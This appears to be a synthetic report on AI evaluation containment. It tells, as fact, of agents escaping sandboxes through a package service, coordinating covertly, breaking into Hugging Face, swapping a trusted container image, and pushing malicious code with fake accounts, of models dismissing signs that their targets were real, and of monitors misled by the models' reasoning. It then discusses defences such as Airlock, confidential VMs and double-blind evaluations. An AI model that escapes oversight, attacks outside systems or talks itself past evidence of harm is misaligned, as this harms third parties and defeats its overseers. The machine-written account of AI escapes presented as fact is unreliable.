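Some reports said the packages had met Level 3 of SLSA's standard, but SLSA says they had not. Level 2 requires a hosted build service that produces authenticated records, which npm's system provides. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot affect another and that no build can reach the signing key, and the attack depended on breaking those rules. SLSA is defending its own standard, but the written requirements support its argument. It also concedes that Level 3 does not cover whether the source code is harmless.

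Simple monitoring might have caught the attack sooner. TanStack's tests had found a problem, and both build runs that published malware ended in failure. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published from failed runs would have flagged them within minutes. TanStack instead learned of the attack from outside researchers, according to InfoQ (2026).

*Separate build systems* limit what one bad component can reach. After March, Dholakia and Jaff planned to run LiteLLM's tests, security scans and publishing in isolated environments and to replace its long-lived passwords with ones that expire. These changes address the March attack. Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that in October the attacker held tokens that could both push and approve a release, and that malicious versions went out on Docker as well as PyPI. Isolating build steps gives little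 protection when one stolen credential controls the whole project.

Another kind of separation is to have someone else rebuild the package from the same source on their own machines and compare the two packages. This would have exposed the March versions of LiteLLM, because the malicious code was in the published packages but not in the public source. The comparison works only if the software comes out identical each time it is built, and it does not detect an attack that changed the source itself.

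### Why an offline sandbox is still exposed

Cutting a sandbox off from the internet stops many of these attacks. The malware in the LiteLLM packages, for example, had to send the data it stole to an outside server, which it could not have done from a sealed sandbox.

Even an offline sandbox needs an operating system, libraries, test questions and updates from outside, and anything malicious among them comes in already approved. In the imaginary evaluation, a poisoned library could enter the package service on Monday and the tool sandbox on Tuesday without anyone opening a network connection to either. It would then have roughly the same access as the model under test, so it could read the test files, interfere with the output that the control program scores, or try to exploit a flaw to escape. An outsider who uses a supply-chain attack therefore doesn't have to break into the guest first.

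The control program, the engineers' laptops and the systems that build the sandbox images all use their own software packages, and the sandbox's network rules do not cover the control program. OpenAI's two infected computers were ordinary staff machines outside any sealed test, but they had access to source code and signing certificates.

Refusing all updates would stop intruders from getting in through them, but it would also leave known flaws unrepaired, including those that could let the model escape the sandbox. Testers can instead reduce the harm by treating even approved components as possibly compromised. They can give the control program a key that works for only one model and one test, keep scores where sandboxed code cannot change them, and start each run from a clean image. A clean image removes whatever an earlier run left behind, but it does not help if the image itself has been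 altered.

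## When does one organisation's escape become another's intrusion?

A package service can carry an intruder's code into an offline sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents used such a service to escape their sandboxes and then broke into Hugging Face, which knew nothing about the test and saw only an attack from outside.

An escape becomes an intrusion when the model, or code it runs, gains unauthorised access to somebody else's system. Whoever is testing the model and the owner of that system then see different parts of the same event. OpenAI and Hugging Face did not connect those parts until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

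### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that a system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure, the machines that run its public service. The agents carried out the attack from start to finish, beginning on machines that process datasets and spreading over a weekend to several internal *clusters*, groups of machines that administrators manage together. The agents got into a limited set of internal datasets and took several credentials.

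The company found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, and it checked that the container images and packages it publishes were clean. Many laboratories load models and test data from Hugging Face, so a change there could have reached them as a supply-chain attack. The agents proposed a change to one of the company's private code repositories, according to OpenAI, but it never reached a release or the production systems.

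Hugging Face's staff had a log of more than 17,000 events to examine. They first gave it to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on the company's own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

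Nobody at Hugging Face could tell whose model had attacked them. They thought the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a downloadable model without any, and they reported the attack to law enforcement. They did not mention the possibility that a company was testing its own models.

Later counts are more exact. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives a total of 17,613 actions over about four and a half days. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems, until the company cut off their access on 13 July. Dubach cautions that the figure of five affected customer datasets covers only the customer content that Hugging Face identified. By OpenAI's count, the agents also ran code on 41 production workers, took full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories and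 gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster.

As far as the records show, the agents did not try to damage anything. Some of their commands could have destroyed cloud resources, but Hugging Face found that the agents issued these only as dry runs, which test whether a command would work without carrying it out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) interprets this as exploration rather than sabotage.

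### What OpenAI's agents were doing

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden text called a *flag*. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, in a version with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that it meant to keep separate. But they all had access to the same package service, and some began leaving messages for one another there. METR read the messages and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face (*Replication of Agentic Security Events*, 2026).

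| Date (2026) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note in the package service asking others for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the package service; around the same time, staff noticed some of this activity | |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the package service; an alert led responders to the evaluation | |
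| 4–6 July | The service failed; responders found the compromise and rebuilt the service | |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests, and agents were on the internet again a day later | |
| 10 July | Agents shared 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that they had found exposed in public | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents broke in and spread to several clusters; Hugging Face cut them off |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
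| 19 July | An alert started a new investigation, while agents took over a research cluster | |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own agents | Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part | |

The companies made the connection when OpenAI's responders contacted Hugging Face to have some of its credentials replaced. The responders had found them among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and its investigators had also come across the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Neither company could have established the full story from its own logs.

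Investigators disagree about why the agents attacked, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) sets out three explanations. Hugging Face thinks the agents guessed that it hosted the reference solutions and tried to cheat. METR found that they most often joined out of curiosity about the program that scored them, hoping to trick it. OpenAI says most of them already had the correct flag but thought the scoring program also checked whether they had used the intended method. The program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

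The difficulty of the test also contributed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. On any of the three accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face because of what they thought it held, so organisations that host test questions or answers may be more exposed to this kind of intrusion than others.

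### The warnings before the break-in

In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the response in July did not know how significant this was, or that the message board existed.

On 27 June a security tool reported scanning on the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

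A third alert came on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made the package service fail. This time responders found that somebody had administrator control of it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and told the vendor. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way to the internet, and three days later they broke into Hugging Face.

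The responders treated the June and July alerts as a fault in the package service. Repairing a flaw is the right response to a fault, but here the same models went back to the same impossible tasks and looked for another flaw. A security team that found a human intruder would also want to remove the intruder. The need for this was harder to see when the intrusion came from a test the company itself had started.

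OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company improved these monitors after the incident, so the claim benefits from hindsight. An alert alone would not have been enough, since the people who received one in June let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a test if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

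### Entry points inside OpenAI

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. These attacks played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but they are more relevant to whether outsiders can get in.

The alert that led to OpenAI's discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of a host machine. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster.

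With this access, agents created several *load balancers*, services that pass incoming traffic to the machines behind them, and made them reachable from the internet. OpenAI says these potentially exposed a limited part of its internal sandbox infrastructure. An outsider who found one would have bypassed the network boundary but still faced any checks made by the machines behind it. OpenAI does not report that any outsider used them. By 20 July it had added controls to prevent new ones, so any exposure was probably short.

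Beginning on 9 July, an agent tried to exploit a different kind of weakness to pass its test, by replacing a trusted container image with one of its own. It managed to replace the image in the package service's cache, which stores the copies that the service hands out. The cache then listed the agent's image under the trusted name, and a container started from that name would have run the agent's code. OpenAI confirmed the swap and found no evidence that anything had fetched or run the substitute.

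For the sandboxes that relied on the cache, this was a supply-chain attack that started inside the company. The agents did the difficult part, which was getting the substitute accepted, but it came from the outside account they had taken over with leaked credentials. For a time, a trusted name in OpenAI's store therefore pointed to material that OpenAI had neither made nor chosen. The effect on a sandbox would have been the same if an outsider had supplied that material.

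OpenAI's report describes one case in which a later intruder benefited from an earlier one. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model in a separate test found key material that the earlier agents had left in the package service. They used it to regain administrator access without repeating the first break-in. The second group was also inside OpenAI, not an outside intruder, but the case shows that somebody with no part in an escape can use what it leaves behind.

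The earlier agents had copied some of that material out of the company, including the package service's signing key, which is used to verify its administrators. They had also put private data from Hugging Face, some of it encrypted, into public repositories there. Even after containing an escape, an organisation must therefore replace every secret the agents could have seen, as it would after a human break-in. OpenAI also rebuilt the compromised cluster.

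An escape can also make a human intruder harder to notice. On 27 June the responders saw network scanning, correctly attributed it to a test and let it continue. But if staff get used to strange activity from tests, they might also let an outsider's activity continue if it caused the same alerts. No one has reported that this happened at OpenAI, where the published account traces all the activity to agents.

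The message board was another possible way in. OpenAI found that agents did not always distrust goals passed on by other agents. When one agent hesitated over whether it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Agents that take instructions from unfamiliar agents would probably also take them from a human stranger.

OpenAI does not report that the agents reached any model's weights, or that the events affected customer data or products. The losses were credentials, control of research machines and confidence in the test environment. OpenAI has since redesigned its research systems to limit how far such a failure can spread.

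### Claude models in an environment left online

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in total. The models were trying to find a flag in a fictional company's network. Anthropic's instructions said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the environment online.

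| Claude model | Runs | Effect outside the test | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and reached a database at a company that shared the fictional target's name | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's systems | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
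| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic had chosen the 141,006 runs because it believed Claude could have reached the internet in them, but its search missed some others that also had access. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. This incident brings the total to seven runs. A much wider search found no other case as serious.

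For the security company, the Mythos 5 incident was a supply-chain attack. Claude did not know the company existed and had published the package for a fictional target. The company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to look for malware, ran it and exposed credentials. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour. As in the OpenAI case, the victim could not have guessed the motive from its own logs, and it first learned of the attack from Anthropic.

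These incidents fit the definition of an escape only loosely. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to get past a working barrier, whereas Claude used a connection that nobody had closed and, according to Anthropic, did not need to hack out of anything. The organisations Claude broke into suffered an intrusion whether or not its actions count as an escape.

Anthropic has changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of *alignment*, the degree to which a model acts as its developers intend. Its later assessment found that the models had explained away evidence that the internet was real and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after adding clues that the environment was real. The clues made the model more likely to mention possible harm,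 but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

In a simulated replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In the newer models, every such action followed output that correctly described the environment as simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the figures imply for real systems.

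The cause affects what a tester should fix. Closing the open connection would be enough if it were the only cause, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened in an isolated environment. But a model that explains away warnings can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested some new monitors that read the model's reasoning, and they missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. Its separate live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, did catch the behaviour.

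An open connection can also allow intrusion from outside, because an agent that reads pages written by strangers may come across planted instructions. Testers who believe the environment is sealed may not have defended against them. Anthropic reports no such attack in these runs. It also says the runs took place on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so an outsider who got in would have gained little beyond the test.

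### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

AISI's July test had an open internet connection by design. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gives models internet access and disables some of their safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems, and AISI began investigating within an hour, according to Cyber Daily.

AISI ran 122 attempts and found 10 in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by one model. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. According to the technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knew of no harm to anyone.

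The most serious attempt was a supply-chain attack by Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it, according to AISI (2026). If the maintainer had accepted it, people who installed the software could have received malicious code from a source they trusted.

The institute then used simulated versions of the test to find out what the model had understood. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less marked behaviour in models from other companies. Anthropic reached a similar judgement about its own model and called the behaviour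 severe, according to Arghire (2026) in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

| Tests | Did the model get past a barrier? | Did it gain unauthorised access to others' systems? | Who noticed first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, several | Yes, at Hugging Face and in a few outside accounts | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | No, although the testers thought there was one | Yes, in four incidents | Anthropic, when it reviewed its records |
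| AISI | No, because it had permission to use the internet | No, the attempts failed | AISI |

An intrusion requires an agent that can reach somebody else's systems and is willing to attack them, but it does not require an escape. A tester may give the agent that access on purpose or by mistake. AISI's early detection may have helped, but the attempts also failed because their targets withstood them. Outsiders' exposure to AI tests depends partly on the tester's network, which they cannot control, as well as on their own defences.

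More cases may emerge. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported two incidents, one with each of two outside testing partners, in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test.

### OpenAI's forecast about attackers

OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to adopt groups of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face. It calls such attacks a "credible near-term threat" to companies and predicts that they will be more sophisticated than its own incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers both the risk that the company's models will hack their way out of its systems and the risk that somebody will use those models, or others, to attack it from outside. In April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, partly because it thought Mythos would attract well-resourced attackers.

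The incidents support part of the forecast. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents started with no special access, only credentials that strangers had exposed publicly. They found unknown flaws and went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, with no human directing them. This is direct evidence that a group of agents can break into a defended company from outside. The attack on OpenAI's own systems is weaker evidence of this because the agents started inside, with a service that OpenAI had given them.

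None of the incidents shows an attacker using such a group. OpenAI's agents also had advantages that most attackers lack. They ran on an unreleased model without the usual filters, and OpenAI let them reason for far longer than its products allow. They worked in very large numbers, although some got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop.

An attacker using OpenAI's public products would have to get past filters that, according to the company, would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. OpenAI also reports that the standard instructions in its products can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring about accidental attacks, but it is little evidence of how the models would respond to criminals who ask for an attack. OpenAI expects models with downloadable weights to reach comparable abilities soon, and an attacker could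 run those without any filter.

OpenAI has an interest in this forecast, because it sells models for cyber defence and a general warning about attackers draws some attention away from its own failure to stop the test in June. But other evidence supports the forecast. Attackers used AI agents heavily when they probed METR in May, and in October outside researchers' agents got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Neither group is known to have reached a test sandbox or a model's weights. This evidence makes the forecast plausible, but there is no public record yet of a hostile group of agents breaking into an AI laboratory.

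## Do containment designs keep outsiders out?

Ten years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Babcock and colleagues imagined an AI that learned to play a video game, exploited bugs in it, and then broke into the underlying computer to get a higher score. They designed their 2016 container with that kind of danger in mind, so that researchers could safely test an AGI without knowing how capable it was or what it wanted. All six of their requirements restrict the AI, but some would also hinder an intruder.

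### The early container designs

The requirement to block unintended channels also helps keep outsiders out, since a machine with no internet connection is hard to reach as well as hard to leave. Besides internet access, Babcock and colleagues were thinking of radio interference and deleted files that remain on a disk. But the requirement leaves intended channels open, including administrators' accounts.

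The container also had to reset the hardware to a clean state after each test, and the AI could never have the access needed to rewrite firmware, the software built into devices. The reset would remove anything an intruder had planted on the machine, unless the intruder had altered the copy used for the reset. The requirement to keep parallel tests from signalling to each other would help on a shared cloud machine, because blocking messages between cooperating programs also makes it harder for another customer's program to spy on a test.

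Repeatable runs, which were meant for studying odd behaviour, would help less against intruders. A different result on the same inputs might reveal that somebody had altered the model or the test between runs. But if an intruder had altered them before the first run, every run would give the same wrong result.

The requirements for logs and automatic checks are written for a threat that comes from inside. The AI must not control its own logs, but the requirement does not restrict the people who run the log store. The checks, which Babcock and colleagues call tripwires, stop the test if the AI enters parts of the system where it does not belong. An intruder with an administrator's account can stay in the parts that administrators are allowed to use and might never set off a tripwire.

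The same assumption shapes their proposal for layered defences. They expected an attacker to reach the outer layers only after breaking the inner ones, and the arrows in their diagram mark ways for the AGI to gain more privileges. An outsider who takes over the host does not need to break the inner layers, so adding more inner layers would not slow the outsider down.

Babcock and colleagues did not think that air-gapping, or disconnecting the machine from every network, would be enough. Air-gapping does not protect the test data or the hardware, and developers may create connections to get around technical problems, which an outsider could also use.

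In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) expanded the design into seven subproblems. Their threat model covers the AI's motives and abilities. They discuss outsiders only under human factors, where they note that a laboratory with a working prototype is likely to attract espionage, but they offer no specific defence against spies. They also warn that an employee might release the system for ideological reasons, but point out that only a few people need to deal with the AI directly, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully.

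Some of their advice depends on the attacker being the AI. They recommend hiding information about the container from the AI, including the manuals for the software and hardware it runs on. Secrecy is normally a weak defence, but they argue that it works better here because researchers control everything the AI learns from. Researchers don't have that control over a human intruder, who can read the same manuals.

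One of their most expensive measures, putting the data centre in a very inaccessible place, would work against outsiders as well as the AI. They expected developers in a competitive race to reject such expensive measures.

### OpenAI's new controls

OpenAI published a plan for rebuilding its research systems in August 2026, after its agents had escaped through a shared package service. The plan assumes that an attacker may compromise any single workload, service or machine. This assumption makes it better suited to intrusion than the 2016 design, because it applies whoever the attacker is. The plan's individual measures still don't protect equally against intrusion and escape.

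| Measure | Against escape | Against intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound connections only to approved destinations | The main purpose | Makes it harder to send stolen data out or to control planted code, but does not stop anyone from entering |
| No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work | Closes the kind of route the agents used | Also cuts off most instructions planted on web pages, though some work can still use a store of cached pages |
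| VM-based sandboxes | Separate the model's code from the host | Little help, since whoever controls the host can still read the VM |
| Two separate layers of network controls | An agent has to defeat both | Limit an intruder who is already in the sandbox |
| Network boundaries that workloads cannot change | Stop agents from opening new routes out | Stop agents from opening a way in, but not an intruder with an administrator's rights |
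| Isolated, restricted or replaced supporting services | Remove less protected routes around the sandbox | Limit what an intruder can reach through a poisoned service |
| Monitoring of accounts, networks and the management layer | Reveals agents that misuse credentials | The most direct measure against stolen accounts |
| Sensors on hosts, and decoys that raise an alarm when touched | Detect agents that gain extra rights | Detect human intruders in the same way |
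| Automated reading of models' reasoning | Can reveal a plan to escape | Cannot reveal a human's plan, but may show a model following planted instructions |
| Fast shutdown of tests by type | Stops the agents | Stops misuse of a running model, but leaves the intruder's access in place |

Most of these measures limit where an attacker can go after compromising one part of the system, and few limit who can get in. The main exception is monitoring of the management layer, which intruders have repeatedly used.

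The locked network boundaries also help prevent both escape and intrusion. During the July incident, agents made some internal machines reachable from the internet. If workloads cannot change their own boundaries, an escaping agent cannot open such an entrance for outsiders.

OpenAI also looks for unusually large transfers on approved connections. This could expose a thief copying a model's weights, but probably not one copying a list of software flaws. In early July, the company had already stopped giving new research workloads the package service credential that many workloads shared. Without a shared credential, an intruder who steals one workload's login gains less, and so does a misbehaving agent.

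The plan contains little about the weights. OpenAI says in its shorter account of the incident that it is tightening access to them, but gives no details. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the part of the redesign that matters most for theft. The omission does not show that the weights are poorly protected, since a company has good reason to keep such details from thieves.

The plan was still incomplete in late August. OpenAI was restarting some research under the new controls while other work waited for upgrades, and it was still developing the company-wide shutdown tool. It had paused some training, and its largest planned run remained on hold. Babcock and colleagues expected developers to refuse delays like these, and OpenAI accepted them only after an incident.

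### Hiding a VM from its own host

The host allocates an ordinary VM's memory, so it can also read that memory. The 2017 guidelines mention homomorphic encryption as one way around this, because it lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), that method is not yet mature enough for the scale and speed at which AI models have to run.

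*Confidential computing* relies on the processor instead. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes an isolated environment that encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine running in such an environment. The processor creates a new encryption key when the VM starts and destroys it when the VM stops. Host software that reads the memory gets only encrypted data.

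The user also has to know that the machine at the other end is a genuine confidential VM running the expected software. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how the processor proves this, a step called *attestation*:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key, and publishes certificates for the matching public keys.
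2. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a short code, or checksum, from it.
3. The chip signs a report containing these codes.
4. The user checks the signature, confirms that the report is new and compares the codes with the ones expected for software the user trusts.
5. Only then does the user send any secret data.

The user still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that it will not collude with the cloud company. The software inside the VM matters as much, because if it includes a remote login service, an administrator could sign in after the check and change the program.

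This technology can protect weights directly. Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic describe systems in which a developer sends encrypted weights to a cloud, and only a VM that has passed attestation can decrypt them. An intruder who controlled the host would get only an encrypted file. For models with dangerous abilities, they suggest keeping the weights encrypted from the start of training, so that even the developer cannot read them directly. Nevo's arithmetic about 50 trusted employees would then matter much less, because few or none of them could copy anything useful.

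The protection has gaps. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover only the stage at which a model answers requests, and they warn that an insecure backup of the weights could defeat the protection. Cloud staff who cannot read a VM may still be able to shut it down, copy it or change its settings through the management layer, unless the provider restricts that too. The protected area must also include the graphics processors, and some recent chips support this. Large models need connections between many of these processors, which the two companies do not cover. Their document sets out design principles and does not describe how Anthropic runs Claude.

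A confidential VM can also make a model harder to contain. The hardware stops both intruders and safety staff from using debugging tools on the host to look inside, so host software can see much less of what a misbehaving agent is doing.

### Airlock

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026) presents a design that tries to deal with a hostile agent and a hostile host at once. A *supervisor* is the program that checks an agent's requests, holds its keys and records its actions. Usually the host's software keeps the supervisor and the agent apart, so an attacker who takes over the host controls both. Putting them in the same confidential VM keeps the host out, but an agent that takes over the VM then controls its own supervisor.

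Airlock runs the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential VMs. The agent's VM has only two external connections, one for network traffic and one for files, and both lead to the supervisor's VM. Trusted firmware prevents the agent and the host from adding another. When the agent requests a web page, the supervisor checks the request against the user's policy and makes the connection itself. The agent holds only fake credentials, and the supervisor substitutes the real ones in requests to approved destinations.

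The supervisor's VM also sends records of the agent's file and network activity to another system, where a ledger accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until its record is in the ledger. An attacker who later takes over the supervisor's VM can stop or falsify new records but cannot rewrite earlier ones. Only a few seconds of other activity, such as file accesses, could go missing.

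The researchers assume that the agent may be hostile from the start and may take full control of its own VM. They also assume that the host, the hypervisor and other VMs on the machine may be hostile and may cooperate with the agent. These assumptions cover both an escape and an outsider who has taken over the host. None of the other designs for running agents described here allows for both at once.

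Its guarantees depend on several conditions. The processor, its firmware and all the software in the supervisor's VM must work correctly. The user must choose sensible policies and deliver them, along with any keys, through a channel that checks who is sending them. Airlock does not cover:

- physical attacks, or faults in the hardware and firmware
- a host that slows the agent down or switches it off
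- harmful use of a service that the policy allows
- every hidden signal between the agent and the host, since the agent could still encode data in the timing of some operations
- tampering with stored files, unless the operator adds separate disk protection.

Users create agents and set their policies through a gateway in the supervisor's VM. An intruder who had stolen a user's account could write a permissive policy there, and the supervisor would enforce it. Airlock would therefore have stopped an intruder who reached a test through the host, but not one who logged in as the contractor in the imaginary evaluation.

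Abdollahi and colleagues measured how the extra separation affects performance. They report file-system performance losses under 15%, except when a program forces every small write onto the disk. In that case, throughput was 35% lower and the typical delay was 2.5 times as long. In their socket tests, throughput between the agent's side and the supervisor's was 51 to 70% lower than when both ran in one VM, though very short messages travelled slightly faster.

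These losses had a modest effect on whole tasks. The researchers ran an agent six times on each of 12 tasks in each configuration. The mean time per task rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%, and the ledger added another 4%. The increase was small because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model, but the work on the local machine alone took 33% longer. An evaluation that moves large files would probably slow down more.

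Processors with the Arm features Airlock depends on were not yet on sale, so the researchers checked that it worked in an emulator and measured its speed on a small circuit board that imitates the features in software. These tests show that the design can run and roughly how fast, but they cannot show that the boundary between the two VMs would hold on a finished chip. The case for Airlock's security rests on reasoning about the design. Versions for Intel and AMD processors would need those companies' help.

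Airlock protects the agent's workspace, its credentials and the record of its actions. It does not protect the weights, which stayed on OpenAI's servers in these tests while the agent used GPT-6.1 Sol through OpenAI's ordinary interface. Protecting credentials still helps against outsiders, because a key to a model is worth stealing. If METR's researcher had run agents in Airlock, an intruder on the host or in the agent's VM could not have read the key directly, but an intruder who controlled the agent could still have sent requests to the model through the supervisor.

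A laboratory could run its weights server in a confidential VM as well. Abdollahi and colleagues mention a design called AgenTEE that puts the agent's software and the software that runs the model in separate confidential VMs, but the design does not account for a malicious agent. No published system yet combines all of these protections.

### Letting outsiders test without handing over the model

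Hurel and colleagues recommended hardware-protected environments to give testers deeper access without giving them a copy of the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports the idea, but notes a gap between the secure systems that are possible and those that organisations have put in place. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposed one such system. In this design, the developer and the auditor load the model, test code and data into protected environments on a third party's machines, run the test and publish signed results in a public registry.

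In 2026, Google DeepMind piloted double-blind evaluations, which keep the test questions from the developer and the model's weights from the tester. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, present the arrangement mainly as a way to prevent a model from training on the questions. Two outside evaluators, the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions, some of them about weapons and cyberattacks. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and AISI had tried OpenMined's software in 2024, but only with a public model and public questions.

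The model and the questions were both inside one confidential virtual machine with a protected graphics processor. Code ran only after both sides had approved it. The party that started the machine could switch it off but had no other special rights. Trask and colleagues suggest that each side could hide parts of its code if software verified that those parts used only approved operations, none of which can send data out.

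In the pilot, nobody could inspect all of the code because removing Google's proprietary components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing this. Google owned the model and hosted the pilot on its own cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. This gives an evaluator less independence than the term "double-blind" suggests, although the arrangement still kept the weights out of the evaluator's hands.

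Small testing organisations benefit most clearly from the protection against theft, because an intruder who breaks into one finds no copy of the weights. The developer's own copies are as exposed as before. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review had replaced computing cost as the main obstacle, and that this human work would grow with every new tester.

The pilot also tested a small model by asking it questions, with no agent running commands. A cyberattack evaluation needs a tool sandbox, and the pilot does not show how to combine its setup with one. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to change its own weights or sandbox, the codes would stop matching and the machine would halt. But Abdollahi and colleagues point out that attestation cannot prove that software remains uncompromised after the check, so the system would need to keep measuring itself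 during the run.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* goes further by proposing to let testers study a model's internal computations without seeing its raw weights. A controlled exit would limit how much information could leave. According to the paper, the underlying hardware is ready for real use, but the special tools for evaluators still need to be built and tested.

### Attacks on the protective hardware

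Whether the hardware keeps outsiders out depends on who has physical access to the machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that an attacker with physical access can defeat the protections on recent Intel and AMD server processors. Their equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They observed the encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory, which leaks information because these chips encrypt the same data in the same way each time.

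From this they recovered keys that an Intel machine uses to prove it is genuine. With those keys, an unprotected machine could pass as a protected one. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running AI work on an unprotected graphics processor. A developer that relied on attestation alone might therefore send its weights to a machine the attacker could read.

RAND's weakest class of attacker could afford this attack but could not get the access it requires. The attacker has to reach a particular server inside a guarded data centre or persuade the victim to use a machine that the attacker owns. The first approach is most realistic for a state or an employee of the cloud company. Checking a machine's location can prevent the second, and some operators outside the AI industry now do this or accept only listed processors. Such checks again require some trust in the cloud operator, which confidential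 computing removes.

Intel and AMD say these products aren't meant to protect against physical attacks, according to SecurityWeek. Chuang and colleagues say Intel has indicated that updating existing processors cannot fix the memory encryption. But RAND's two highest security levels require protected environments that withstand physical attacks, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. For the most dangerous models, locks and guards therefore have to provide the protection that the chips lack. The attack is not direct evidence about Airlock, which uses Arm's technology, but Airlock isn't designed to protect against physical attacks either.

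### The designs compared

| Design | State of development | Escape by the model | Intrusion into the test environment | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container of 2016 and 2017 | Proposal | The main purpose | Partial: closed channels and clean resets help, but administrators and spies get little attention | Hinders copying by the AI, not by staff or by an intruder on the host |
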